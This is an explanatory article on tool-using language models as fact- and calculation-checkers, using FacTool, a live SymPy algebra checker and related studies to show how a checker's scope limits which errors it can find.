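# Tool-using language models as fact-checkers, and how a checker's scope decides which errors it finds

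## How a language model checks claims with outside tools

A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, using patterns from a large body of writing. The reports, algebra and computer programs it writes may contain a wrong date, a wrong sum or a reference to a paper that does not exist. A checker is a system that judges whether such an output is correct, and the generator is the model that wrote it. Many checkers are language models, and often the same model generates the output and checks it. A tool-using checker also calls outside software, such as a search engine, a Python interpreter (which runs Python code), a database of publications or a proof checker, and bases its verdict on the result.

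Having a model reread its own answer is simpler than calling tools, which takes time and money. Researchers have tested rereading since 2023, and their results explain much of the interest in tools.

### Self-review without tools

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer and answer again without outside information, which they called intrinsic self-correction. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, GPT-4 got 95.5% right at the first attempt, 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. Llama-2, a weaker model, fell from 62.0% to 36.5%. Earlier studies had reported gains, but in two of them the experimenters had used the answer key to stop the review once the answer was right, so the model could not change a correct answer to a wrong one. With the same help, GPT-4 rose to 97.5%.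 In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) also traced the problem to detection. Models could correct a mistake in a chain of reasoning when told where it was, but could not find it themselves.

Those models are long out of date, and newer "reasoning models" write out long working, often re-examining it, before they give a final answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) looked at what eight of them did after first reaching an answer to a mathematics problem. Over 90% of the re-examinations left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the output, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points, whereas Huang and colleagues had found a loss. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) similarly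 reports that full written reasoning often led to the same wrong answer that the model had given without any.

A model may miss its own error because it lacks the knowledge to see it, or because it fails to apply knowledge it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by planting the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own reply. Across 14 models without reasoning training, accuracy was on average 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the error was in the model's own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the error shrank that gap by 89.3%, so the models mostly had the ability to catch the planted errors. They caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of the errors they had made themselves, even when Tsui presented those errors as someone else's work. The models may lack the knowledge to catch the rest, in which case rereading the same text would not help.

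Starting a fresh session does not help much either. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models that read both images and text judge their own answers to questions about medical images, each time in a new context. The models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. All six were more likely to accept their own errors than errors from other models, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. When a model solved the question again without seeing its earlier wrong answer, it made the same or a compatible error 79.0% of the time. Medical images are a hard case, and the rate of false acceptance was 22 to 34 points lower on general images. But the same problem occurred during the development of *QED* (2026), a system for writing mathematical proofs. When one model served as both prover and checker in separate calls, it often missed subtle flaws.

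Training can improve self-review considerably. According to *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), even small models judged their own solutions much more accurately after training on that task. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a generator that tended to call its own proofs correct even when a separate checker easily found flaws, so its developers rewarded it for admitting errors. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a self-checking phase added to training because even advanced reasoning models often struggled to judge their own work without a known right answer.

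Language models correct their errors more reliably with outside evidence than without it. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, compares published results on arithmetic, commonsense questions, planning and code. Self-correction without an outside signal had mixed results and was often harmful, while external or stronger feedback improved on the baseline in every case listed. *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (Zou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested four current models on 170 competition problems. The models averaged 42.2% at first, and four methods of review in plain language raised that to between 45.9% and 50.3%. The paper's own method, which checks a solution claim by claim and calls mathematical software where needed, reached 63.8%. The comparison is not quite equal, because on one of the models this method used about two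 and a half times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as the best plain-language review. The method also combines tools with a more careful way of dividing the work, and the gain comes from both.

### The pipeline

Chern, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *FACTOOL*, divided tool-based checking into claim extraction, query generation, tool querying, evidence collection and a final comparison of claim with evidence. Much the same order recurs in later systems, with one more step at the end to combine the verdicts. An invented paragraph shows how it goes:

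> The public library in Marlow Bay opened in 1962. It lent 18,400 books in 2023 and 21,300 in 2024, or 39,700 over the two years. Okafor (2021), in *Reading Habits in Small Towns*, surveyed libraries of this size. Lending rose in the year the new reading room opened, so the reading room caused the rise.

The first step is claim extraction, in which a language model pulls out the units that the checker will test, such as a short factual statement, a calculation or a reference. The model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "it" with "the public library in Marlow Bay". Later steps will not test anything this step leaves out. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) compared four extraction methods on long answers from Microsoft's Copilot. The methods captured between 56.1% and 92.2% of the verifiable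 pieces of information. Some omissions are deliberate. Their own method drops a whole sentence if it has two possible readings and the context does not settle which is meant, even if part of the sentence is clear and testable.

A checker may also extract a claim but not check it. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for long research reports by AI systems, sorts claims into six types and checks only those with a source, either cited in the sentence itself or recoverable from earlier text. Its example of a claim without a source is that certain solar panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane. That claim may well be false, and a reader might care, but the checker has no document to compare it with. Little theory exists to guide these choices. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 121 works on formal methods in fact-checking, found none that formally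 specifies how to put a claim into checkable form.

Next, the checker turns each claim into a query suited to a tool. The date becomes a search phrase, the sum becomes a line of Python, and the title of Okafor's study goes to a bibliographic database. The checker runs the queries and collects the results, which are snippets of web pages, the value "True", and either a catalogue record or an empty list.

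A judge then compares the evidence with the claim and gives a verdict. For the sum, the Python result is already the verdict. For the date, the judge is usually another language model call, which has to determine whether the snippets are about the right library and whether "opened" refers to the building or the institution.

Finally, the checker combines the verdicts. Zou and colleagues accept a solution only if every claim passes, and stop checking at the first claim that fails. Han and colleagues instead calculate scores such as the share of claims that the sources support. Under either rule, a sentence has no effect on the result if the checker took no claim from it.

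| Part of the paragraph | Query | Tool | What a positive result establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Marlow Bay public library, year of opening | Search engine | The pages found give 1962 |
| Sum | 18400 + 21300 == 39700 | Python interpreter | The addition is right, whatever the origin of the two figures |
| Reference | Title, author and year | Bibliographic database | A work with these details exists |
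| Inference | None | None | Nothing |

The inference that the reading room caused the rise in lending is the weakest part of the paragraph. Lending may have risen because the library extended its hours or because the town's bookshop closed. The mistake is the step from "in the same year" to "because of", and none of the checker's queries tests that step. The checker could search for "the reading room caused the rise", but it would then count a local news page that repeated the statement as support.

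### Scope, and two ways to miss an error

The scope of a checker is the set of error types it could detect if every step worked perfectly. For the library paragraph, the scope includes wrong dates, wrong sums and references that do not exist. It does not include faulty inferences or misdescriptions of real studies. If Okafor had surveyed schools, for example, the reference would still match the catalogue, so the checker would miss the error.

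An out-of-scope error is one that isn't expressed in any claim the checker tests, so better execution cannot catch it. An in-scope miss is an error that the checker could have caught but passed because extraction, evidence or judgement failed. Suppose the library really opened in 1926, but the search engine returns a page about a different library that opened in 1962, and the judge accepts it. This is an in-scope miss, which a better search engine or a more careful judge would prevent. Neither would catch the error about the reading room. Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026) describe their algebra checker's scope more plainly than most developers do, stating in *Catch It Where It Happens* that it can overlook misread questions, wrong strategies and valid calculations from a mistaken premise.

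When a checker passes an output, it has judged only the tested claims to be correct, so the output may still contain other errors. A checker can also reject correct content, which is called a false alarm.

In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how accurately language models check their own work with tools. They studied ten agents, language models that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer, and compared each agent's own test results with the official grader's results on its first complete solution. The agents' tests passed 90.25% of correct solutions, so false alarms were uncommon. But the agents detected only 61.43% of wrong solutions, and just 51.52% of the solutions that passed were correct.

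A pass was weak evidence that a solution was correct, partly because most first solutions were wrong. Of 1,000 solutions, about 320 would be correct and 290 of those would pass, but about 260 of the 680 wrong ones would pass too. GPT-5.5 detected 49.60% of its wrong solutions, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B detected 69.75%. Yet a solution that passed was correct 64.21% of the time for GPT-5.5 and 29.75% of the time for Qwen3.5-9B, because GPT-5.5 made far fewer errors. Luo and colleagues counted even a narrow test, such as whether a file exists, as a check, so some undetected errors may be ones that the agent's test could not have revealed. The detection rates do not separate these from errors that the test could have revealed but the agent missed.

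A checker can confirm every claim it tests and still miss an error because it left something untested. Zou and colleagues illustrate this with a problem that asks for all real roots of an equation. The proposed answer is 2 and −1. Substitution confirms both, so a checker that tests only the proposed roots accepts the answer. But the solution dropped the root −2 when solving *x*² = 4. To find the omission, the checker has to test whether the solver found every root of *x*² = 4, a claim that appears nowhere in the solution.

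Zou and colleagues prove when passing every check guarantees a correct and complete answer. Each claim must follow from the conditions of the problem and the claims before it. If the checker reliably confirms this at every step, then by induction all the claims follow from the conditions alone. Each requirement for completeness must also follow from at least one claim on the list. Mathematical software can provide strong evidence about the individual steps. The proof assumes that the list covers everything, but in practice a language model writes the list.

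### The chance of catching an error

To catch an error of type *k* by way of the evidence, four things have to go right in turn:

- a claim of the kind that the checker tests expresses the error (probability *s*);
- given that, extraction picks the claim up (*e*);
- given both, the tool returns the evidence needed (*r*);
- given all three, the judge reads the evidence rightly (*j*).

The chance of a catch is the product:

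*P*(catch | error of type *k*) = *s* × *e* × *r* × *j*

Each factor's value depends on the type of error. Every probability after *s* is conditional on the steps before it, so the steps need not be independent. The formula leaves out cases where the checker rejects a paragraph containing an error because of a false alarm about something else in it.

Suppose that 1,000 paragraphs contain one wrong date each, and that *s* = 0.95, *e* = 0.88, *r* = 0.80 and *j* = 0.90. The value for extraction is close to the 87.6% that Metropolitansky and Larson measured for their own method, though they counted all verifiable content, not just errors. The other three values are invented. A testable claim expresses the wrong date in 950 of the paragraphs. Extraction picks up 836 of these claims, the search engine finds the right evidence for about 669, and the judge flags about 602. The checker therefore catches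 about 60% of the errors, although each step works at least 80% of the time. Of the 398 errors that get through, 50 are out of scope (perhaps because the text only implies the date) and 348 are in-scope misses.

The judge has known faults. *When Verification Fails* (2026) describes models that accept a claim after testing only its most prominent condition. But a perfect judge would raise the catch rate for dates only from 60% to 67%. Making extraction and search perfect too would raise it to 95%, the value of *s*.

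For the faulty inference, *s* = 0, so the product is 0 × 0.88 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0, and it would still be 0 if every later step were perfect. Only adding a new kind of claim can change that, as Zou and colleagues do with the claim that no root is missing. For the library, such a claim might be that lending did not rise equally in similar towns without a new reading room. The checker would then also need a tool that could find those towns' lending figures.

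## A calculator check that passes wrong solutions: FacTool

FacTool, an early tool-using checker from July 2023, covers four tasks with three outside tools. Chern and colleagues defined what counts as a claim in each task and stated that their mathematics checker tests calculations but not the reasoning that connects them. They scored the system on both single claims and whole answers, so the effect of this limit can be measured. With GPT-4 writing the checks, FacTool passed none of the false calculations in its mathematics test, but it passed 20 of the 53 wrong solutions.

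### Four definitions of a claim

| Task | Claim | Tool | Condition for a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | A factual statement of at most 15 words | Google Search | A language model judges that the search results support it |
| Writing code | The whole piece of code | Python interpreter | Its outputs match those of most alternative solutions |
| Mathematics | One calculation and its stated result | Python interpreter | Python gets the same result |
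| Reviewing literature | A reference: title, year and authors | Google Scholar | All three agree with the first search result |

The code checker has no answer key, so the language model writes three test inputs and three solutions of its own. The checker treats the most common output for each input as correct.

The checker verifies a reference by searching for its title, on the assumption that a real paper will be the first result. It doesn't test whether the paper is suitable to cite, which Chern and colleagues left for future work. A review can therefore describe a real paper wrongly and still pass, a problem that also affects later reference checkers.

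In mathematics, FacTool prompts the model to list every arithmetic operation between known numbers and to leave out anything that contains a variable. (Later systems that check algebra during generation cover variables.) The model then turns each calculation into a line of Python. For "30 / 3 = 10" the line is `print(round(30/3, 7) == 10)`, which prints "True" or "False". FacTool rejects the whole solution if any line prints "False" and passes it otherwise.

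This rule doesn't match the paper's own definition of a correct solution, which is one that solves the given problem. A solution can fail to solve the problem even if all its arithmetic is right.

### The mathematics test

The test used 100 problems from GSM-Hard, a version of the GSM8K school problems with much larger numbers. ChatGPT answered them without tools, and 47 of its solutions were right and 53 wrong according to the GSM-Hard answer key. The researchers marked 246 of the 284 calculations extracted from these solutions as right and the other 38 as wrong.

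The paper reports precision, the share of passed items that are right, and recall, the share of right items that pass. For single calculations, FacTool with GPT-4 had a precision of 100% and a recall of 97.97%. It passed 241 of the 246 right calculations and none of the 38 false ones.

For whole solutions, recall was 95.74% and precision 69.23%. The counts follow from these two figures:

- 95.74% of the 47 right solutions is 45, so 45 right solutions passed;
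- these 45 were 69.23% of everything that passed, and 45 / 0.6923 = 65, so 65 solutions passed in all;
- 65 − 45 = 20, so 20 of the 53 wrong solutions passed.

Almost a third of the solutions the checker passed had the wrong answer, even though its score for calculations was nearly perfect.

The same arithmetic gives the counts for the other checkers in the test. In two of them, the model looked for errors in the work without tools, and in one of those two it first saw three worked examples of how to do so.

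| Checker | False calculations passed (of 38) | Wrong solutions passed (of 53) | Right solutions rejected (of 47) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, no tools, no examples | 21 | 31 | 12 |
| ChatGPT, no tools, three examples | 22 | 34 | 5 |
| ChatGPT with Python | 1 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-4, no tools, no examples | 16 | 44 | 7 |
| GPT-4, no tools, three examples | 13 | 30 | 5 |
| GPT-4 with Python | 0 | 20 | 2 |

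Python clearly helped GPT-4, which passed 10 fewer wrong solutions and rejected 3 fewer right ones than it did with three examples and no tools. Python also made the choice of model almost irrelevant, because it left almost no false calculations for the stronger model to catch. Without tools, and with three examples, ChatGPT passed 22 false calculations and GPT-4 passed 13. With Python, ChatGPT passed 1 false calculation and 19 wrong solutions, while GPT-4 passed no false calculations and 20 wrong solutions.

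A single "False" would have led GPT-4 with Python to reject a solution, so none of the 20 wrong solutions it passed can have contained a false calculation that it tested. Some may contain a false calculation that was not extracted. The score for single calculations would not show this, because it covers only the calculations that ChatGPT extracted.

In the formula *s* × *e* × *r* × *j*, both *r* and *j* were 1 for false calculations in this test. FacTool rejected 33 of the 53 wrong solutions, so *s* × *e* was at most 33/53, or 62%. It may have been slightly lower, because the checker also flagged five correct calculations and may have rejected a few wrong solutions only because of those flags. The data don't give separate values for *s* and *e*.

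### The price of 5,364,765 glasses

Chern and colleagues illustrate the limit with one of the problems, in which Kylar wants to buy 5,364,765 glasses. A glass costs $5, but every second glass costs only 60% of that price.

The number of glasses is odd, so Kylar pays the full price of $5 each for 2,682,383 of them and $3 each for the other 2,682,382. The total is 2,682,383 × 5 + 2,682,382 × 3 = $21,459,061.

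ChatGPT uses *x* for the number of full-price glasses and correctly works out that the total cost is 2*x* + 16,094,295. The value of *x* should be half the number of glasses, rounded up. But ChatGPT sets the total cost equal to 5,364,765 × 5, the price of all the glasses without any discount. It then correctly calculates from this equation that *x* is 5,364,765, which would mean that no glass is discounted, and gives the answer as $26,823,825.

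The table follows the solution and the tests that FacTool ran on it, leaving out a few trivial ones.

| Step in the solution | What FacTool tests | Result | Is the step right for this problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A discounted glass costs 60% of $5, or $3 | 0.60 × 5 = 3 | True | Yes |
| The discounted glasses cost 3(5,364,765 − *x*) = 16,094,295 − 3*x* | The two sides are equal when *x* = 1 | True | Yes |
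| All the glasses cost 5*x* + 16,094,295 − 3*x* = 2*x* + 16,094,295 | The two sides are equal when *x* = 1 | True | Yes |
| This total equals 5,364,765 × 5 = 26,823,825 | 5,364,765 × 5 = 26,823,825 | True | No, it ignores the discount |
| So 2*x* = 10,729,530 and *x* = 5,364,765 | 2*x* = 10,729,530 when *x* = 5,364,765 | True | No, *x* is 2,682,383 |
| Kylar pays 2(5,364,765) + 16,094,295 = 26,823,825 | 2 × 5,364,765 = 10,729,530 | True | No, the total is 21,459,061 |

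The mistake is in the fourth step, which correctly calculates 5,364,765 × 5 as 26,823,825 but then gives this product as what Kylar owes. FacTool extracts only the calculation as a claim, so the false statement about what Kylar owes is an out-of-scope error.

The Python code that tests the fifth step even uses the solution's wrong value of *x* to check that 2*x* is 10,729,530.

Several of the extracted claims contain a variable, contrary to the extraction instructions. Some of the tests of these claims could not detect an error. For the claim that 2*x* + 16,094,295 equals the "total cost", the model chose *x* = 5, calculated 16,094,305 from the formula, and wrote code confirming that the formula gives that value. Any formula for the total would have passed this test.

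Two lines of Python could have exposed the error, one to halve 5,364,765 and round up, and another to compute the right total. But the checker would first need to extract a calculation of how many glasses Kylar buys at full price, and the solution doesn't contain one.

A demonstration that Chern and colleagues published with the software shows the kind of error that FacTool catches. A grocery order of $7,023,116 has a 25% fee, a $3 delivery charge and a $4 tip. The solution adds the right four amounts but gets $8,779,902, which is $1,000 too much. FacTool finds the false sum and rejects the solution, but it passes the solution to the glasses problem, which gives an answer $5,364,764 too high.

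### Errors in the answer key

The figure of 20 wrong solutions depends on the GSM-Hard answer key, which two groups have since found to be unreliable. *An Empirical Study of Data Ability Boundary in LLMs' Math Reasoning* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the first 50 problems that its own model had apparently got wrong, and found that the key was wrong in 25 of them. The key was generated automatically by running code for each problem with new numbers, and the numbers in the code did not always match those in the reworded problem.

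Liao, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *MARIO*, found the same fault, along with problems whose official answer makes no sense, such as a negative number of cups. They advise researchers not to use GSM-Hard until someone corrects it. Chern and colleagues had noticed the negative answers and chose only problems with positive answers, but this does not remove the other errors.

If ChatGPT correctly solves a problem whose answer key is wrong, FacTool passes the solution because its calculations are right, but the key marks it as wrong, so the case counts as one of the 20. The model that Chen and colleagues tested got about 37% of GSM-Hard wrong by the key's own conventions. If the key is wrong in half of those cases, it is wrong for roughly 18 problems in 100. This estimate is rough and comes from a different sample of problems, but errors in the key could explain a good part of the 20, so that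 figure is best read as an upper estimate.

Problems with the key affect the comparison between checkers less, because all of them were scored against the same one. The glasses example doesn't depend on the key, since anyone can work out the total by hand.

### The other three tasks

Tools also reduced the number of wrong answers that passed in the other tasks. The counts below, again calculated from the published precision and recall, compare GPT-4 using FacTool with GPT-4 given three examples and no tools.

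| Task | Wrong answers passed with tools | Wrong answers passed without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 2 of 27 | 7 of 27 |
| Writing code | 12 of 53 | 33 of 53 |
| Reviewing literature | 0 of 90 | 48 of 90 |

(For code, the paper's description of the data gives 55 faulty programs, but its scores fit 53.)

Errors outside the checker's scope could not have lowered its seemingly perfect result for literature reviews. For mathematics and code, the researchers judged each whole answer by the answer key or by the tests supplied with HumanEval, the set of programming problems used. For questions and literature reviews, they instead counted an answer as right if all its extracted claims were right. A review that cited real papers but misdescribed every one of them would therefore have counted as correct.

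In question answering, FacTool with GPT-4 rejected 9 of the 23 right answers. Answers contained between four and five statements on average, and one false alarm was enough to reject the whole answer. The choice of model also mattered much more than in mathematics, because a language model has to interpret the search results. With ChatGPT as the judge, FacTool classified 74.25% of single statements correctly, slightly fewer than the 75.54% that ChatGPT classified correctly without searching. In one case FacTool rejected the statement that the modern fortune cookie was invented in the United States, on the grounds that a man in San Francisco had invented it.

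The paper's analysis of failures includes several in-scope misses:

- GPT-4 passed the statement that Jupiter is less dense than Saturn, although the search results gave densities of 1.33 and 0.687 grams per cubic centimetre.
- A program for counting vowels ignored capital letters. It passed because all three test words were in lower case.
- A program for writing numbers in binary form gave the wrong output for zero. The test inputs did include zero, but the model's own solutions all had the same bug, so the majority output was wrong too.

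Better execution would have prevented all three. A more careful judge would have compared the two densities, and a more varied set of test words would have included a capital. The binary case is harder to prevent, because running more solutions from the same model may only reproduce the bug.

Other failures on the paper's list are false alarms. The mathematics checker rejected 60,444,034 / 12 = 5,037,002.83 because the Python code allowed almost no difference for rounding. The reference checker rejected two real papers, one on the drug MDMA because the title did not match and another because the checker failed to match the authors.

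In the published demonstration, the checker also rejected the well-known textbook *Data Mining: Concepts and Techniques* by Han, Kamber and Pei. The first search result was a work with a similar title by someone else. Such failures were rare in the test, where FacTool with GPT-4 accepted 30 of the 33 correct references and none of the 153 false ones.

That leaves the glasses problem and the unsuitable citation as out-of-scope errors.

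### The same limit with newer models

The 2023 versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 are long out of date, and a current model would rarely get the glasses problem wrong. But if a stronger model extracted only calculations, FacTool would still test only those calculations and miss other errors in the solution.

Some later systems kept a similar boundary. *OpenFactCheck* (2024), a framework for building and comparing fact-checkers, excludes reasoning errors from its evaluation and leaves them for future work, on the grounds that they belong more to mathematics and reasoning tasks.

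Tools remained useful to newer models acting as judges. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), GPT-4o judged solutions to mathematics problems, both with and without tools for checking facts, code and calculations. The tools raised its accuracy from 75.41% to 92.75%. When GPT-4o used a stronger judging method, they raised it only from 87.91% to 92.55%. A better judging method could therefore provide some of the same improvement without tools.

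The kind of error left to find has changed more, because many generators now run Python themselves. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, on 1,000 competition problems for which code is helpful but not sufficient. Each model attempted the problems with and without a Python interpreter. With Python, the average share of correct final answers rose from 37.8% to 43.3%.

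The researchers then looked only at solutions with a correct final answer and had GPT-5 rate the errors in the reasoning. With Python, arithmetic and algebra errors became less common, but unjustified steps, false assumptions and invalid strategies became more common for nearly all the models, and fewer solutions were free of errors. A typical fault was running code on many cases and treating the result as proof that a statement always holds.

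This evidence is limited because GPT-5 alone judged the error types, and the researchers checked by hand only a small set of solutions that their measures had already marked as suspect. They confirmed the fault in 54.3% of those. The final answers were also right, so the results concern bad arguments more than wrong answers. But a calculator check would pass such arguments for the same reason it passes the glasses solution.

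The difficulty of the problem also affects how many errors a calculator check misses. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) sorts the errors a model made without tools on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Calculation errors were frequent with both three and four numbers, while planning errors, such as correct arithmetic that misses the target, were much more common with four. So on harder problems, a checker of single calculations can still find errors, but it also misses more. If the generator has already done its arithmetic in Python, the checker mostly repeats calculations that were already correct.

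## Checking algebra while the model is still writing

A checker that reads only finished solutions finds an error after the model has built the rest of the solution on it. The checker that Elimelech and colleagues published in November 2026 tests equations while the model is still writing. It also covers equations with variables, which FacTool's instructions exclude. It uses pattern matching to find the equations and SymPy, a Python library for algebra, to test them, without calling a language model.

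### How the checker works

As each small piece of the generator's text arrives, the checker looks for newly completed equations and splits a chain such as *a* = *b* = *c* into *a* = *b* and *b* = *c*. SymPy then compares the two sides of each equation numerically. If the equation contains variables, SymPy substitutes sample values for them and allows a small difference for rounding, so a pass doesn't prove that the two sides are always equal. Each check takes about 22 to 25 milliseconds on a CPU, while the model keeps writing on a GPU.

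An equation can hold, fail, be impossible to evaluate or take too long to check. Only a failure interrupts the model. The checker then deletes whatever the model wrote after the faulty step, usually a few words at most, but leaves the step in place. It adds a short remark, phrased as the model's own second thought, that the line is wrong and its two sides have different values. The model has to work out the correction itself. After three interruptions in one answer, further failures have no effect.

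### What the filters leave out

Many equations define a symbol or hold only for certain values of a variable. "*x* = 5" may define *x*, and *x*² + 2*x* + 1 = 0 is true for only one value of *x*. Testing these at sample values would produce false alarms, so the checker skips equations with a single symbol on one side and equations whose two sides contain different variables. It also skips very short or empty equations.

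These filters put some real errors out of scope, as the following invented lines show.

| Line in the solution | Error | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|
| (*x* + 3)² = *x*² + 9 | The term 6*x* is missing | Rejects it, because at *x* = 1 the sides are 16 and 10 |
| *x* = 7/2 | The right value is 5/2 | Skips it, because one side is a single symbol |
| *x*² + 6*x* + 8 = 0 | The problem gives 5, not 8 | Skips it, because *x* is on one side only |
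| (*x* + *y*)² − (*x* − *y*)² = 4*x* | The right side should be 4*xy* | Skips it, because *y* is on one side only |
| "The function always rises, so it has no root" | A rising function can have a root | Skips it, because it contains no equation |

The fourth line is a plain algebra mistake of the kind the checker is meant to find, but the filter skips it because it has the form of an equation to be solved. The filter would also skip the false equation in FacTool's glasses problem, 2*x* + 16,094,295 = 26,823,825.

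The checker can still raise false alarms because it tests each equation without using the problem statement. If a problem states that *x* is positive, √(4*x*²) = 2*x* is correct, but the equation fails at *x* = −2, where the sides are 4 and −4. For the same reason, the checker misses misreadings of the problem, wrong strategies and false premises, which its developers list as limits.

### A correct calculation from a false premise

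*AMTFV* (Zou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a false premise. A competition problem asks for the sum, rounded to the nearest whole number, of the fractional parts of *aⁿ*/97 for all whole numbers *a* and *n* from 1 to 96. Each fractional part is *r*/97, where *r* is the remainder when *aⁿ* is divided by 97.

The model assumed that for every *n* the 96 remainders are the numbers 1 to 96 in some order, which add up to 4,656. It then calculated 96 × 4,656 / 97 = 4,608. The arithmetic is right, but the assumption holds only if *n* and 96 have no common factor. When *n* is 96, for example, every remainder is 1, so they add up to only 96. The correct answer is 4,529.

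The live checker would confirm that 1 + 2 + … + 96 = 4,656 and that 96 × 4,656 / 97 = 4,608. It would skip the false equation, which sets the sum of the remainders equal to 4,656 for any *n*, because *n* appears on only one side.

AMTFV finds the error by testing a different claim, that the final answer solves the original problem. A language model describes the calculation needed to solve the problem, and a second model call turns the description into exact Python code. Here the code added all 9,216 remainders, divided by 97 and got 4,529.

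Two versions of an earlier method, ProgCo, had this claim in scope and still missed the error. The first wrote a correct program for the same sum, but the model predicted the program's result instead of running it, and wrongly predicted that it would match 4,608. The second does run Python, but it tried to divide the enormous powers directly and ran into the limits of ordinary decimal arithmetic. It then went back to the original reasoning and accepted it.

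Across seven model settings and 170 competition problems, AMTFV raised accuracy by an average of 8.8 percentage points, compared with 4.7 for ProgCo with Python. It corrected 18.4% of the wrong answers and changed 2.8% of the right ones to wrong. Its weak point is that it relies on a language model to describe the problem. If the model misread the question when solving it, it may misread it again when checking.

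### How much the live checker helps

Elimelech and colleagues tested the checker on 2,700 easy to intermediate problems from ASyMOB, their earlier benchmark of symbolic mathematics. These problems suit the checker because their solutions consist largely of equations. Three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, answered each problem five times with the checker and five times without.

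To see where the gains came from, the researchers separated out the flagged answers, those in which at least one check failed. For the runs without the checker, they applied the same checks to the finished text. This let them compare flagged answers that had received corrections with flagged answers that had not.

Accuracy rose by 6.0 to 10.2 points among flagged answers and did not measurably change among the others. The overall gain should therefore be close to the share of answers flagged times their accuracy gain.

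| | Qwen3-30B | Gemma-4-12B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the checker | 62.4% | 45.2% | 23.4% |
| Accuracy with the checker | 68.0% | 48.2% | 24.8% |
| Overall gain, in points | 5.6 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Share of answers flagged | 53.1% | 41.5% | 21.8% |
| Gain among flagged answers, in points | 10.2 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Share × gain, in points | 5.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

The products come within 0.3 points of the measured gains. The remainder comes from rounding, small changes among unflagged answers and slight differences in the flagged share between the two conditions. Gemma-4-12B and Qwen3-4B gained almost the same amount per flagged answer, but Gemma's overall gain was twice as large because the checker flagged twice as many of its answers.

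Qwen3-4B made the most mistakes and received the fewest flags. Without the checker, 76.6% of its answers were wrong, but the checks flagged only about 22% of its answers, and so at most 29% of the wrong ones. Repairing every flagged answer would have raised its accuracy to about 45% at most. Its answers were about half as long as Qwen3-30B's and may have contained fewer equations to test, but the published figures don't show whether they did.

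A failed check doesn't always mean the final answer is wrong. Qwen3-30B got 37.6% of its answers wrong without the checker, but at least 53% contained a failed check, so at least 15% were correct despite one. Some of these failed checks may have been false alarms, and others may have caught real slips that the model later fixed or that didn't affect the result.

The models also don't always fix a flagged error. Depending on the model, 21% to 51% of the wrong answers with a failed check became right in the runs with corrections. Some of that would have happened anyway, because the models often solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Such problems, which Qwen3-30B had solved in one, two or three of four other attempts, accounted for about 82% of its net gain. The remark identifies a wrong line, which helps only if the model can do the step correctly.

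Answers were only 6% to 7% longer on average. The experiment did not compare feedback during writing with the same feedback after the model had finished, so it does not show how much the timing matters.

*interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) compares checking during the reasoning with checking only the final answer, using a similar system that also interrupts the model and cuts the text back. With the same checks and up to four attempts, the model solved 97.9% of maze problems when checked during its reasoning and 88.8% when checked only at the end. On a set of programming problems, the figures were 76.5% and 64.0%. Early feedback evidently makes errors easier to repair, but it doesn't change which kinds of error the checks can detect.

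### Widening the reach

If the gain per flagged answer stayed at 6.0 points, doubling the flagged share for Qwen3-4B to about 44% would raise its overall gain to roughly 2.6 points. To cover more answers, Elimelech and colleagues suggest adding other tests that need little compute, such as whether the units in a scientific formula match or whether the figures in a financial calculation add up. They also suggest training models to write out intermediate claims that a program can test, much as chip designers add circuits solely to make faults easy to find.

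Bhat and colleagues' system uses a language model to pull the needed values out of the reasoning, so it can test steps that contain no equation. In one experiment, adding more kinds of check raised a model's score on 114 customer service tasks for a telephone company. The model scored 32.2% without checks, 42.1% with checks written from the company's rulebook, 71.1% after adding checks based on failures in a few recorded runs, and 87.7% after also adding checks based on each customer's request.

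One missing check concerned extra mobile data. The rulebook allowed up to 2 GB, but the task required exactly 2 GB, so a checker that followed the rulebook would have accepted a smaller amount. Bhat and colleagues found this gap by reading records of failed runs, and they say that ensuring the checks catch every violation is an unsolved problem. The later gains may also be smaller on tasks with other kinds of failure.

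Another approach is to make the model write every step in a form a program can read. In *SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a model solves logic puzzles by stating one deduction at a time, such as "Alice, pet, cat", and a program rejects any deduction that contradicts those already accepted. The program checks every deduction, but only for consistency. If no clue gives the cat's owner, the model can make up the claim that Alice owns it, and the program will accept that claim. If the cat is really Bob's, the program will then reject the correct deduction. The checks alone also helped less than hints about which unsolved item to try next. In repeated tests, the model solved 72% of the puzzles with only the checks and all of them with only the hints.

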